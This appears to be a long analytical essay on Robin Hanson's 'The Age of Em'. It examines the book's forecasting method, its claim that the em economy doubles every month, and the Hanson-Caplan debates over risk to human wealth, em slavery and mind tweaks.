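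Hanson called the book a "travelogue" when he spoke to Fitch, but his more careful comparison was with economic history. Economic historians often try to describe a whole society, using theory to fill the gaps between surviving documents. Hanson said he does much the same with fewer details to anchor on. But a historian can find a new document that proves the theory wrong, and Hanson has no documents from the em era.

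Fieldwork differs even more from Hanson's method, because an ethnographer watches what people do, asks them why, and often finds that their answers don't match their behaviour. Someone living among ems might discover that half of them mute the clan's coaching voice, or ask it only about love affairs. Such details are evidence because the people studied could have behaved otherwise. Hanson derives his details from his theories, so even those that seem lifelike can't be used to check the theories.

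The anthropologist Robert Textor developed ethnographic futures research in the 1970s as a form of interview in which people describe an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most probable future for their own society. The interviews provide data about what people now hope and expect, whereas Hanson is trying to find out what would happen, whether or not anyone expects it. Interviews could still help him in places. Researchers could ask lawyers and programmers whether they would accept a destructive scan, and on what terms they would agree to be copied. The answers would be evidence about the first ems, though people may be bad at predicting what they would do.

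### One scenario instead of several

Professional futurists usually write more than one story. In scenario planning, they pick a few important uncertainties and write a small set of contrasting scenarios that cover a wide range of outcomes. A planner working on ems might ask whether governments will ration copying and whether the transition will be sudden. The planner would then write a story for each of the four combinations, and a company could check whether its plans would work in all four.

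Hanson describes one scenario in great detail and discusses variations briefly near the end. He says this approach "seems taboo among many professional futurists". But in Baum's experience, futurists are open to a wide range of approaches, and he sees no reason for them to reject this one.

Sandberg's review suggests being wary of any single forecast because it will usually turn out to be wrong. Extra detail also makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true as a whole. Scenario planners reply that each of their stories makes sense only as part of a set, so none should be judged alone. Hanson can't give that reply because he offers only one scenario. Sandberg instead describes it as a "vivid prototype" that lies somewhere in the middle of the possibilities and that readers can modify.

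Writing a single scenario lets Hanson follow the connections within it much further. With four scenarios to write, he would have had less room to notice that em speed limits city size, or that copying changes the age of the workforce. But readers learn much less about what would happen if governments rationed copying.

Sandberg suggests first testing how well the scenario survives modest changes to its assumptions, then looking for the smallest changes that would radically alter the outcome. The inferences about age, tasks and cities allow a rough version of this test. If typical ems ran four times slower, they could meet across distances of 60 km instead of 15 km, and they would still have reason to form cities. If the fatigue rate doubled, spurs would be shorter but would otherwise change little. But if governments allowed only one copy of each person, short-lived spurs would mostly disappear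 and the workforce would again need people of every age. The scenario depends much more on unrestricted copying than on any of the numbers.

Sandberg considers Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology the closest precedent. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler worked out what machines that build things with molecular precision could do, though no such machines existed. Hanson's argument has a similar form, but Drexler relied mainly on physics and chemistry, so engineers can check his calculations against laws that apply equally to machines nobody has built. Hanson's claims about signal delay can be checked in the same way, but not his claims about religion or friendship.

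### Near and far thinking

Hanson has a psychological reason for including so much detail. Construal-level theory holds that people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about close ones, which Hanson calls far mode and near mode. Caplan uses these terms in his post on Bet On It to say that in far mode he is delighted his friend has finally written a book, but in near mode he is frustrated by its uneven quality.

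Hanson told Fitch that people in far mode rely more on moral principles and more easily believe things that sound nice. In near mode they attend more to practical constraints, expect more exceptions to their theories, and are less confident that those theories describe what happens. Most people think about the future in far mode, as a utopia or a dystopia with little detail. Hanson wants readers to think about it in near mode, so he describes cooling pipes and office meetings. Sandberg adds that responding to a world is also more urgent when it is seen in near mode than when it is a mere possibility.

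Hanson knows that the same detail can mislead. He worries that novelists persuade readers of a premise by surrounding it with vivid detail that is no evidence for it, and that critics will accuse him of doing the same. He responds that he offers each detail only tentatively and "almost never" combines several to reach a further conclusion.

This defence mostly holds for the inferences above, except those about speed and city size, which support each other. But it answers only the logical part of the worry. A reader who has pictured an em's office and colleagues may become more confident that ems are coming, even if Hanson never uses those details as an argument. Finding out whether the details make readers more careful or just more convinced would take an experiment, such as giving two groups the same argument, one with the details and one without.

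On Bet On It, Caplan calls the result "hard social science fiction", a term he thinks he got from the economist Alex Tabarrok. Hard science fiction writers try to stay consistent with the known laws of physical science, and Hanson tries to respect the known laws of social science as well. The label describes his ambition well, but consistency is a fairly weak requirement. An author can obey every law of physics and still invent any number of different spaceships. Similarly, many different em societies would be consistent with supply and demand, including some with strict limits on copying.

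## How can an economy that doubles every month be called stable?

Hanson describes the em economy after it has settled down, yet he has it double in size every month. In a stationary economy, output and population stay about the same from year to year, but an economy can also settle into a constant growth rate. Output and population then keep rising, but output takes as long to go from 100 to 200 as from 1,000 to 2,000. Economists call constant growth a steady state if the main proportions, such as the share of income that goes to wages, also stay the same.

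Farming economies were nearly stationary by human standards, doubling only about every 900 years. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and people still plan careers and pensions around it. Hanson's em economy is stable in roughly the same way, in that its growth rate and way of life change little. He does expect firms, clans and cities to grow with the economy, and the em population to grow even faster than output as hardware gets cheaper.

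### How fast could factories copy themselves?

Investment today eventually runs short of workers. A standard growth model has:

output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

Here A stands for technology, and α is about one third, because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, as Hanson noted in IEEE Spectrum. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 26 percent, so each round of investment brings a lower return than the last. But a factory that makes hardware for ems is making workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, so the return on investment doesn't fall. Economists call this an AK model, because output equals a constant, A, times capital, K. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds similar reasoning behind recent forecasts of explosive growth from AI.

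Such an economy's growth rate depends on how much of its output people reinvest and how quickly its capital can reproduce itself. According to Hanson, the ems' speed adds little to growth, presumably because a kilo-em costs about as much to run as a thousand ems at human speed.

Hanson estimates the reproduction time from machines that already exist. In a passage quoted in Caplan's Econlib review, he cites 3D printers that could print about half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half also took three days, a printer could copy itself in six days, which Hanson rounds to a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying would take 33 days, or about five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing technology could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

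This is closer to an upper limit on growth than a forecast. A printer that can copy itself in a week would take four weeks if it spent three quarters of its time printing other things. The half that it can't print presumably includes the electronics, which need separate factories. An em economy would also have to double its chip plants, power stations and cooling pipes every month, and its growth would be limited by whichever essential item took longest to double.

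Growth is slower in Hanson's more formal work. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes his model of machine intelligence, in which output grows 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. In 2008 he thought that making workers as fast as they were needed could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. That alone would shorten the doubling time only to between four and eight years, and the rest of the speedup would have to come from cheaper, better computers. So the one-month figure depends heavily on the printers and on an argument from history.

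### The jumps between eras

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimates that the foraging population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming. If the next era brings a similar jump, he writes, the economy will double every week to every month. The book gives the same range.

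The range doesn't follow from those numbers. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The explanation is probably in the statistical work behind the argument, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). In Hanson's preferred model in the 2000 revision, the industrial revolution is unfinished, and the world hasn't yet reached the underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives 38 days and nine days, or about a month and about a week.

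The predicted doubling time depends on the choice of model. Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. One model adds up four exponentials, while his preferred one has three and lets each era blend suddenly or gradually into the next. They fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. To predict the next doubling time, Hanson assumes that one of the past jumps in growth rate repeats. The preferred model gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on the jump. The sum of exponentials gives anything from about 18 days to four years, close to the range of one month to four years in his June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*.

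Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred model only 22-fold, though its estimate of the underlying doubling time was almost right. The preferred model also implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has studied long-run growth. This is a reason to start from the observed doubling time of 15 years instead of 6.3, and so to expect an em economy to double every three weeks to three months.

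The early data are also thin. Hanson bases his case for steady growth among foragers on two population estimates and a finding that genetic evidence "cannot reject exponential growth". Open Philanthropy instead interprets the same history as growth that has sped up, on average, as the economy got bigger. If so, there may have been no steady eras to compare, and there may be no reason to expect one among ems. Hanson tried a simple curve of this kind, but its average error was 10 percent and it reached infinity in 2004. A growth modeller who joined the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

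The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule determines when we should extrapolate from past eras. Nobody would use past economic transitions to predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York, because we can predict them much better from the physics of the explosion. Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". This is a good reply to someone who only appeals to uncertainty. But the factory argument is another basis, and two jumps are a very small sample, so the history is most useful as a rough check on that argument.

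| Hanson's text | Basis | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, mailing-list post, 1998 | Past eras | One month to four years |
| Hanson, growth-modes paper, 2000 revision | Past eras, preferred model | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| The same paper | Past eras, simple sum | 0.05 to 4 years |
| *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, 2001 | Formal growth model | 18 months |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | Past eras | A week to a month |
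| *The Age of Em*, 2016 | Factories and 3D printers | A few weeks to a few months |
| *The Age of Em*, 2016 | Past eras | A week to a month |
| *The Age of Em*, 2016 | Figure chosen for the rest of the book | One month |
| Later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* | Past trends | Every few months or faster |

### On an em's clock

If output doubles every month, it grows 4,096-fold in a year. A human investor whose $1,000 kept pace would have about $4 million a year later. An em's subjective doubling time is the calendar doubling time multiplied by the em's speed. For a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, one month is 1,000 subjective months, or about 83 years. The economy around it grows by about 0.8 percent per subjective year, compared with nearly 5 percent a year for today's economy, which doubles every 15 years. Over a career of 100 subjective years, a kilo-em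 would see output grow 2.3-fold, while a human who works for 45 years in today's economy sees it grow eightfold.

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling, so that their early training stays useful. If the economy doubled every week instead of every month, a kilo-em would see a doubling every 19 subjective years, not much slower than our economy doubles. Ems could restore the doubling time of 83 subjective years by running about 4,300 times faster than humans, but they would then have to be within 3.5 km of each other to meet comfortably. The claim that ems would see slow change is therefore more robust than the estimate that the economy would double every month.

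Physical things don't speed up with the ems, so a building that takes a week to put up takes 19 years on a kilo-em's clock. Hanson also expects investors to care much less about durability. If interest rates are about as high as the growth rate, as he suggested in 2008, rent due in a year is worth 1/4,096 of the same rent today, and a building that lasts ten years is worth hardly more than one that lasts one. Hanson expects buildings to last less long than ours and single-use products to become more attractive, though a building that stood for a year would still be a thousand years old to a kilo-em.

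In the *Introduction*, Hanson writes that an era of a year or two may seem like "several millennia" to typical ems. At 1,000 times human speed, it would seem like one or two millennia, which is still a very long time for a way of life to stay the same. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that ten subjective centuries leave room for "lots of cultural and social change". Each em might see little change in its own lifetime, but ems in the last month might find the customs of the first month as foreign as we find those of the Middle Ages. Hanson says he is describing the early em era, and a single picture of ordinary life probably fits only part of the period.

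### Hundreds of bottlenecks

Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He had known the historical argument for years, since Hanson thanked him for comments on the growth-modes paper, but he thinks it has no appeal. He finds the 3D printers superficially appealing, but says hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, and that zoning alone could do it. He expects Hanson to answer that the em economy would start wherever the rules were friendliest, but replies that even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten those in power. He also expects natural resources and good locations to run short, and says that if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, and in a later post on Econlib (2016) he wrote that the world economy will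 never double annually, much less monthly.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument could have been used to rule out the jumps to farming and to industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and says the book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He also asks whether such obstacles would last when overcoming them might let a city or nation dominate the world. The arithmetic supports him, since a city that began with a thousandth of the world's output and doubled it every month would match the rest of the world's output in about ten months. His reply is strong against zoning, since only one government has to relax its rules, but weaker against shortages of copper or cooling water, which the city would have to buy from places that were still growing slowly.

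Caplan replied on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", not just some bottlenecks. On the arithmetic alone, this is his best point. The em economy needs 4,096 times as much of every essential input after one year, and nearly 17 million times as much after two. It might get through the first few doublings by using idle factories and easily mined ore, then slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked in a comment under Caplan's later post which bottleneck couldn't be doubled within a year however far technology advanced, but nobody in the thread named one.

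The two also disagree about what probability to start from. Caplan says that almost all fantastic claims are false, so he starts near zero and finds nothing in the book that should raise the probability much. Hanson suspects that Caplan would have given equally low odds to manned flight in 1850. Caplan replies that manned flight already existed in 1850, and that predicting an invention is different from predicting that it will quickly transform society. He can accept a 1 percent chance of ems within a century, but he thinks one in a million is a generous probability for monthly doubling even if ems arrive.

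Caplan's figure of one in a million seems far too confident. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan therefore has to be almost certain that those models fail here, although growth rates have apparently jumped more than fiftyfold twice before. His doubts about a doubling time of one month are much better supported than his view that the growth rate wouldn't even double. He predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree with him, but he cited no survey.

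### Slower explosions

Writers on AI and growth often call growth "explosive" at rates far below Hanson's. A common threshold is 30 percent a year, which doubles output in about 2.6 years. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* uses 20 percent, which doubles output in just under four years, and reports that many growth models reach that rate if machines can do every task. This supports Hanson's claim that replacing labour could greatly change the growth rate, but gives little support for a doubling time of one month.

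The closest comparison is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which estimates that automated factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with today's physical technology and full automation of mental work. Hanson's answer to nearly the same question was a few weeks to a few months. *The Industrial Explosion* does forecast that physical labour will eventually double in days or weeks, but only after nanotechnology is developed, and it expects growth to keep speeding up along the way. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the paper quotes an estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, which would mean the economy was not in a steady state.

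The same commenter thought that even these factories might not be able to grow that fast on solar power. For example, if making a solar panel takes as much energy as the panel generates in a year, the number of panels can't double much more than once a year on their own power. Ems could design better panels, but thinking faster wouldn't increase the amount of sunlight.

Some bottlenecks to growth might ease. In an Epoch AI discussion, one speaker points out that it is hard to divide a big project among people who each understand only a small part of it, and another replies that much larger artificial minds could relieve this problem. Hanson's ems couldn't do so in the same way, because he assumes that nobody can redesign or merge them, though copying a whole team would help a bit. The Foundation for American Innovation's sceptical case relies on falling research productivity. This matters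 less for ems than for most AI forecasts, because Hanson expects the em economy to grow less through innovation than through building more ems.

Slower growth would make an em's world more stable. If the economy doubled once a year, a kilo-em would see a doubling every 1,000 subjective years. An em running at only 100 times human speed could fit a century-long career into one doubling and meet others up to 150 km away. So typical ems might be slower and their cities larger, but much of daily life could stay as Hanson describes it. Wages could still fall close to the cost of hardware, because scarce hardware would be expensive to rent and minds would still be cheap to copy. But humans would probably keep their jobs longer.

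### A small risk, many times a year

A world that changes slowly for ems may not be safe for humans. Hanson hopes that humans can live on their investments, partly because ems would rely on the same laws and financial system to protect their own property. Caplan replied on Econlib that ems live through millennia in one human year. He estimated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent.

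If the risk is the same for each generation and independent of what happened before, the chance that it happens at least once in n generations is:

1 − 0.995^n

The risk reaches 39 percent at 100 generations. But a kilo-em lives only 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, so 100 generations would last only ten years each. At 25 years per generation, there are 40 generations and the risk is about 18 percent. Caplan's figure would be right for 2,500 subjective years, which fits Hanson's loose phrase "several millennia" better than it fits the typical em speed he describes. Over an era of two calendar years, the corrected risk is about 33 percent.

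The correction doesn't help humans much. An 18 percent chance of losing everything within a year is frightening, and the 0.5 percent risk per generation is only an illustration. At 5 percent per generation, the yearly risk would be 87 percent. Caplan also expects the risk to rise, because ems would develop a separate identity and have fewer ties to humans with each generation. But the risks may not be independent across generations. If the danger depends mostly on whether the first ems and humans set up sound institutions, later generations add less risk than the formula implies.

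Hanson answered that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what happens to humans after the era ends. Caplan pointed out that his own argument was about the first year, and asked what was wrong with it. Hanson's later summary of the debate doesn't return to the question. He had partly answered it in his 2008 article, where he argued that wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, so robots well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. But staying integrated is hard when a five-second human sentence lasts about 83 minutes for a kilo-em.

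### Why only a year or two?

Earlier eras gave way to later ones, and Hanson expects something to replace the em era within a year or two. By his count in IEEE Spectrum, the economy doubled about nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. At one doubling a month, a similar number would take seven to ten months.

He gets a similar answer by asking when other AI would catch up. On Overcoming Bias he estimates that, at past rates of progress, ordinary AI research would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. Three centuries is 20 doublings of today's economy. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which would take the em economy ten months. But if half of em growth comes from building more ems rather than from innovation, the economy doubles twice for each step of progress, and the era lasts 20 months.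 A later commenter wrote that the post had aged badly. If other AI takes much less time than Hanson thought, the era will be shorter or never start.

Some critics think ems would end the era almost at once by working on AI themselves. In the extreme version that Hanson discusses, a million excellent researchers running at a million times human speed do three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. He replies that they would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, and that measured research progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. Taking the square root cuts a speed-up of a hundred billion to about 300,000, which still finishes three centuries of work in about eight hours. The cost would rule this out early on, but many billions of ems at a thousand times human speed could do as much work as many trillions at human speed. So Hanson depends mostly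 on his claim that useful innovation comes mainly from outside formal research.

Physical limits would stop monthly doubling fairly soon. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes Hanson as saying that a million more years of recent growth would multiply the economy by 10^3000, which seems physically impossible. (Doubling every 15 years would give about 10^20,000, which strengthens his point.) An economy that doubled every month would reach 10^3000 in about 830 years. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, using cement production as a rough measure of industry, calculated that monthly doubling could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years. Doing so at Earth's distance from the sun would take closer to three years, but the era would still have to end or slow down soon afterwards.

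The era could also be shorter than the transition that leads to it. In a talk, Hanson allowed ten years or less for the transition, followed by a year or two of monthly doubling. The book covers the transition in much less detail than the settled economy. Ems would experience that year or two as a thousand years or more in which to settle their customs and firms, while human owners, courts and parliaments would have only the year or two. Hanson's picture of a settled economy is therefore least secure where ems have to deal with humans.

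## Would selected and altered copies still behave like people?

Most of the book depends on the premise that ems are human, so findings about humans apply to them. For a newly made em, this is true almost by definition. Hanson describes an em as having the same mental habits and styles as the person it came from, and he told Horgan that ems get their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". But employers would choose whom to copy, and they might alter the copies. If they chose very unusual people or altered the copies a lot, studies of ordinary workers would be a poor guide to ems.

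Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind while assuming that ems are "just as human as you or me". His evidence is how little the book says about biological humans. He later estimated that they get about 2 percent of the book and said a truly agnostic author would have given them half. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan called this "bizarre", since humans would become fabulously rich and stop working almost overnight, which could change how many children they have, how they compete for status and what they believe.

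The book has a real gap on consciousness, but most of Hanson's forecasts depend only on how ems behave, and an em might behave exactly like a person whether or not it is conscious. People's beliefs about consciousness still matter to the forecasts because they would affect how the law treats ems.

### A few hundred originals

Hanson allows for selection by inferring, from the traits that go with productivity today, that ems tend to be married, religious, smart, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and early risers. Very strong selection can turn a weak tendency into a noticeable one. Suppose a trait and productivity are both normally distributed and have a correlation of only 0.1. The most productive worker in 10 billion is about 6.4 standard deviations above average in productivity, so their expected level of the trait is 0.1 × 6.4 = 0.64 standard deviations above average. The typical em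 would then have more of the trait than about 74 percent of people, but ems from different clans would still vary almost as much as people do now.

A reader's review on Hardcover objects that if several hundred people supply all the ems, their peculiarities matter more than overall trends. Peculiarities mostly average out over 300 people, but not within a profession that one clan dominates. If the best contract lawyer is shy, for example, nearly all contract lawyers will be shy. So Hanson's method should work better for ems in general than for any particular trade.

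### Caplan's argument for docile slaves

Caplan has a more serious worry about selection. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. He expects owners to copy the most "robot-like" humans, by which he means humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. After weeks of debate, Caplan set out his reasoning in five steps:

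1. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, and people feel only mild empathy for other mammals.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copy and what situation the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their self-interest, and slavery would be an option.
3. Moral and legal barriers aside, employers have only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that they don't know how much each worker can really do. This is especially true if they can choose docile people in advance.
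4. Copying would give them that knowledge. An employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieve, then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did any less.
5. Humans would stay in control. Treating ems more kindly would cost more and more as the em economy grew, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

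Caplan concludes that "a large majority" of ems would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality. He considers this a great outcome because humans would be rich and safe, and he doesn't think ems would be conscious. Such ems would also remove most of the danger to human property that he calculated for Hanson's version of the em era.

Slavery and docility would undermine different parts of the book. An enslaved em with an ordinary personality would still get tired, make friends and resent its boss, so much of Hanson's psychology would still apply, though his chapters on careers and politics might not. If ems were docile and had hardly any personality, little of his sociology would apply. The steps also conflict somewhat, because an owner can use pain to threaten ems only if they fear it much as humans do.

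### How much would an owner pay for docility?

Hanson agrees that ems may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but thinks analogies with humans would still be useful. He points out on Overcoming Bias that between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week. Today's workers also accept far more explicit ranking than most foragers or farmers would have. Despite these differences, people use what they know about humans today to understand earlier humans.

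Hanson also argues that the most productive people alive are the best evidence of what ems would be like. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (2016), he says the most productive people he knows are "not remotely" robot-like, and he asks Caplan to name any workers who are. He attributes half of Caplan's disagreements with a sample of the book's pages to this issue.

Caplan replied on Econlib that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening them. Owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. In *My Caplan Turing Test* (2016), Hanson answered that docility can be a top priority only if rebellions are frequent and costly. In that case, slaves have a big disadvantage compared with free workers. Otherwise, owners have little reason to prefer docile people to talented ones.

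We can extend Hanson's figures on talent to estimate how much output an owner would lose by choosing a more docile person to copy. If ability follows a normal distribution and each extra standard deviation multiplies output by about 1.265, the best worker in the world is 4.5 times as productive as the median. The tenth-best then produces about 10 percent less than the best, the hundredth-best about 18 percent less, and the thousandth-best about 25 percent less. So an owner who chose the most docile of the top ten would lose at most about 10 percent of output, while one who chose from the top thousand could lose up to about 25 percent.

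When ems earn only about 10 percent more than their hardware costs, owners can't afford to look much below the ten most talented candidates. The most docile person in ten is pretty compliant, but far from robotic. To make it worth choosing the most docile person in a thousand, controlling an ordinary em would have to cost up to a quarter of what it produces, and slavery that expensive would struggle to compete with free labour. Caplan's case would be stronger if docility and talent usually went together. It would also be stronger early on, when wages were still high and owners had few rivals.

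Researchers should be able to find better evidence on both questions. Psychologists could measure how compliant the top performers in various jobs are compared with their colleagues. Records of old slave sales could show what buyers paid for compliance. Hanson found no data on docility itself, but he found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with a guarantee that they wouldn't run away.

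### What history says about slavery

This finding comes from *The Future of Slavery* (2016), a quick review that Hanson wrote after Caplan told him to read the economics of slavery. Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which owners have combined in four main ways:

- **Full control.** The owner decides almost everything and uses pain to force people to do work they hate, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton.
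- **Mixed control.** The slave decides many of the details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs.
- **Debt.** The person owes a fixed sum or a share of income, but is otherwise mostly free to choose a job and a home.
- **Ransom.** The slave, or the slave's associates, buy the rights back, often by taking on a debt.

Hanson concludes that full control might suit some em jobs, but most would be too complex for it. Owners might prefer mixed control or debt for those jobs, but an employer can get much the same result from a free worker in debt. He also doubts that docility would help. Psychologists class it as part of passivity, which goes with being more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to experience. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs.

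In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) found several errors in the review, though he admitted he had no idea what an em was. Robin Hanson had put slaves at about 10 percent of the population in the American South, but the share ranged from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Robin Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1 or 2 percent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that nobody knows the number, and that as many as 10 percent of former slaves in one set of interviews said their father was white. He also knew of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery.

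Hanson suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why Southern owners didn't convert slavery into debt, though he thought it more likely that full control was especially productive on plantations. He also gave better credit markets as one reason to expect less slavery in future. But the South had well-developed credit markets, and owners used them to buy slaves. Good credit therefore doesn't make slavery disappear, so Hanson's case for expecting less of it has to rest mainly on the complexity of em jobs. The South isn't a very good test of that argument, because so many of its slaves did field work.

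Hanson also argues that slaves have rarely been a majority, but this is weak evidence about ems. By his own account, most slaves came from wars, and slave populations usually shrank between wars because raising children took too long to be profitable. Hanson accepts that ems can be copied without raising children, and says that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole slave sector of the economy. Whether slavery became common would then depend on whether employers preferred slaves.

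Low wages would give owners little reason to enslave ems. If an em costs $100 a year to run and would earn $110 as a free worker, an owner could gain at most $10 by enslaving it. If slavery made the em 10 percent less productive, it would produce only $99 and the owner would lose money, even before paying anyone to watch it. But this protects ems only after wages have fallen. An early em lawyer who costs $100 to run and earns $300 would be worth up to $200 a year to an owner. Employers would therefore be most tempted to use slavery during the transition, and a law that allowed it then might remain in force after slavery stopped being profitable.

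### Stalin's nuclear scientists

Hanson says that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other motivations. Caplan answers that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit. He thinks terror works even for complex tasks when workers can't quit, and cites the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's top scientists worked "in the shadow of death", couldn't flee, and soon produced a bomb. Caplan agrees that most Soviet and Nazi slave labour was unproductive, but says this was because the camps existed to crush hated enemies, not to maximise output.

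The Soviet bomb is a weak example because it shows only that frightened people can do excellent physics, not that fear made them better at it. Caplan also cites no source for it. The Soviet scientists had American designs from spies, and Stalin rewarded success lavishly as well as threatening to punish failure. American scientists, who didn't fear execution, had already built a bomb in about three years, compared with four for the Soviet crash programme.

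The Soviet Union's prison design bureaus would make a fairer test. Engineers such as the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked in them as convicts, and historians could compare what the same people produced before, during and after imprisonment. A commenter on Econlib made a similar comparison of one man, whom he had employed on work release from prison. The man was too frightened of being sent back to disagree with his employer, and he was less productive than when he later worked for the same employer as a free man.

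Another commenter argued that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward an employer can and can also make threats. But slaves have little reason to believe their owner's promises, since, unlike free workers, they can't leave if the promises are broken. A slave who reveals a faster way to do the job may just get a higher quota.

Caplan thinks copying would solve the problem of setting quotas. If an owner threatens to execute every slave who falls below the 90th percentile, 90 percent of them will die. But copies of the same em have nearly the same ability, so an owner would know how much to demand of each one. Caplan and Hanson disagree less about history than they seem to. Both say owners treated some skilled slaves better. Hanson attributes the better treatment of slaves in complex jobs to incentives, while Caplan attributes that of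 artisans to owners not knowing how productive they were. So their main disagreement is about whether copying would make complex work easy to measure.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, doubts it. He commented on Caplan's post that a few dozen trial copies would provide good information only if tasks stayed much the same for a long time. He added that a human owner who checks on em workers once a day would see them only once every few years of their lives. For a kilo-em, the gap is 1,000 days, or a little under three years. McCluskey compared these workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries.

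An owner could have fast ems do the supervising, but would then have to trust the supervisors. McCluskey expects em managers to feel as much empathy for em workers as human managers feel for human ones, and asks what would stop ems from starting their own companies. So Caplan's argument seems most plausible for short, standard tasks, where an owner can compare thousands of copies doing the same thing. Hanson expects spurs to do a lot of this kind of work.

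### What the first volunteers would expect

In his most direct reply, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that because he expects the first scans to destroy the brain, either the first people scanned see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will. They would be successful people in a world that forbids slavery, and few of them would give up their bodies to become property.

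This is a good argument that the first ems wouldn't be slaves. It also works against Caplan's claim that most people wouldn't see ems as human, since anyone who believed that would regard the procedure as suicide. But it offers little evidence about later copies. Volunteers could be wrong to expect good treatment, and someone could steal a copy and run it in secret. Hanson says that most ems fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture and slavery. He also expects that the next scans would be of the "most promising young children", who can't consent in the way a famous lawyer can.

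Whether the law would protect ems depends partly on how much people sympathize with them. Caplan expects people to treat ems even worse than animals, and more like characters in a video game. He mentions *Twilight Zone* episodes in which everyone's attitude changes once they learn that somebody is a machine. As a commenter replied, this is extremely weak evidence, and in other fiction people feel terrible about hurting a machine that shrieks. Researchers could get better evidence by having people talk to a convincing machine, telling some of them that it was a copy of a real person, and measuring how much they would pay to keep it from harm. It would be harder to stay indifferent to the first real ems, because each would remember its family and presumably contact them.

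### Simulated stimulants and reward switches

Even if employers copied ordinary people and treated them as free workers, the copies might not stay ordinary. Alexander, a psychiatrist, argues on Slate Star Codex that the small mind tweaks Hanson allows are enough to remove most of what makes ems human.

Alexander expects many tweaks to resemble psychiatric drugs, but with much stronger and more precise effects. Ems have no bodies to suffer side effects, and engineers could apply a tweak to just one small region of the brain. They could also test it on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any that died from a backup. Hanson suggests that many ems might accept tweaks that suppress sexual desire. Alexander says a high enough dose of an antidepressant can already do this, and he expects such tweaks almost as soon as the em era begins.

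Alexander argues that if employers could switch on the focusing effect of Adderall whenever it was useful, without addiction or damage to health, they would have no reason to withhold it from anyone. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy at work. With these tweaks, the employer could just increase the dose instead of ending the em.

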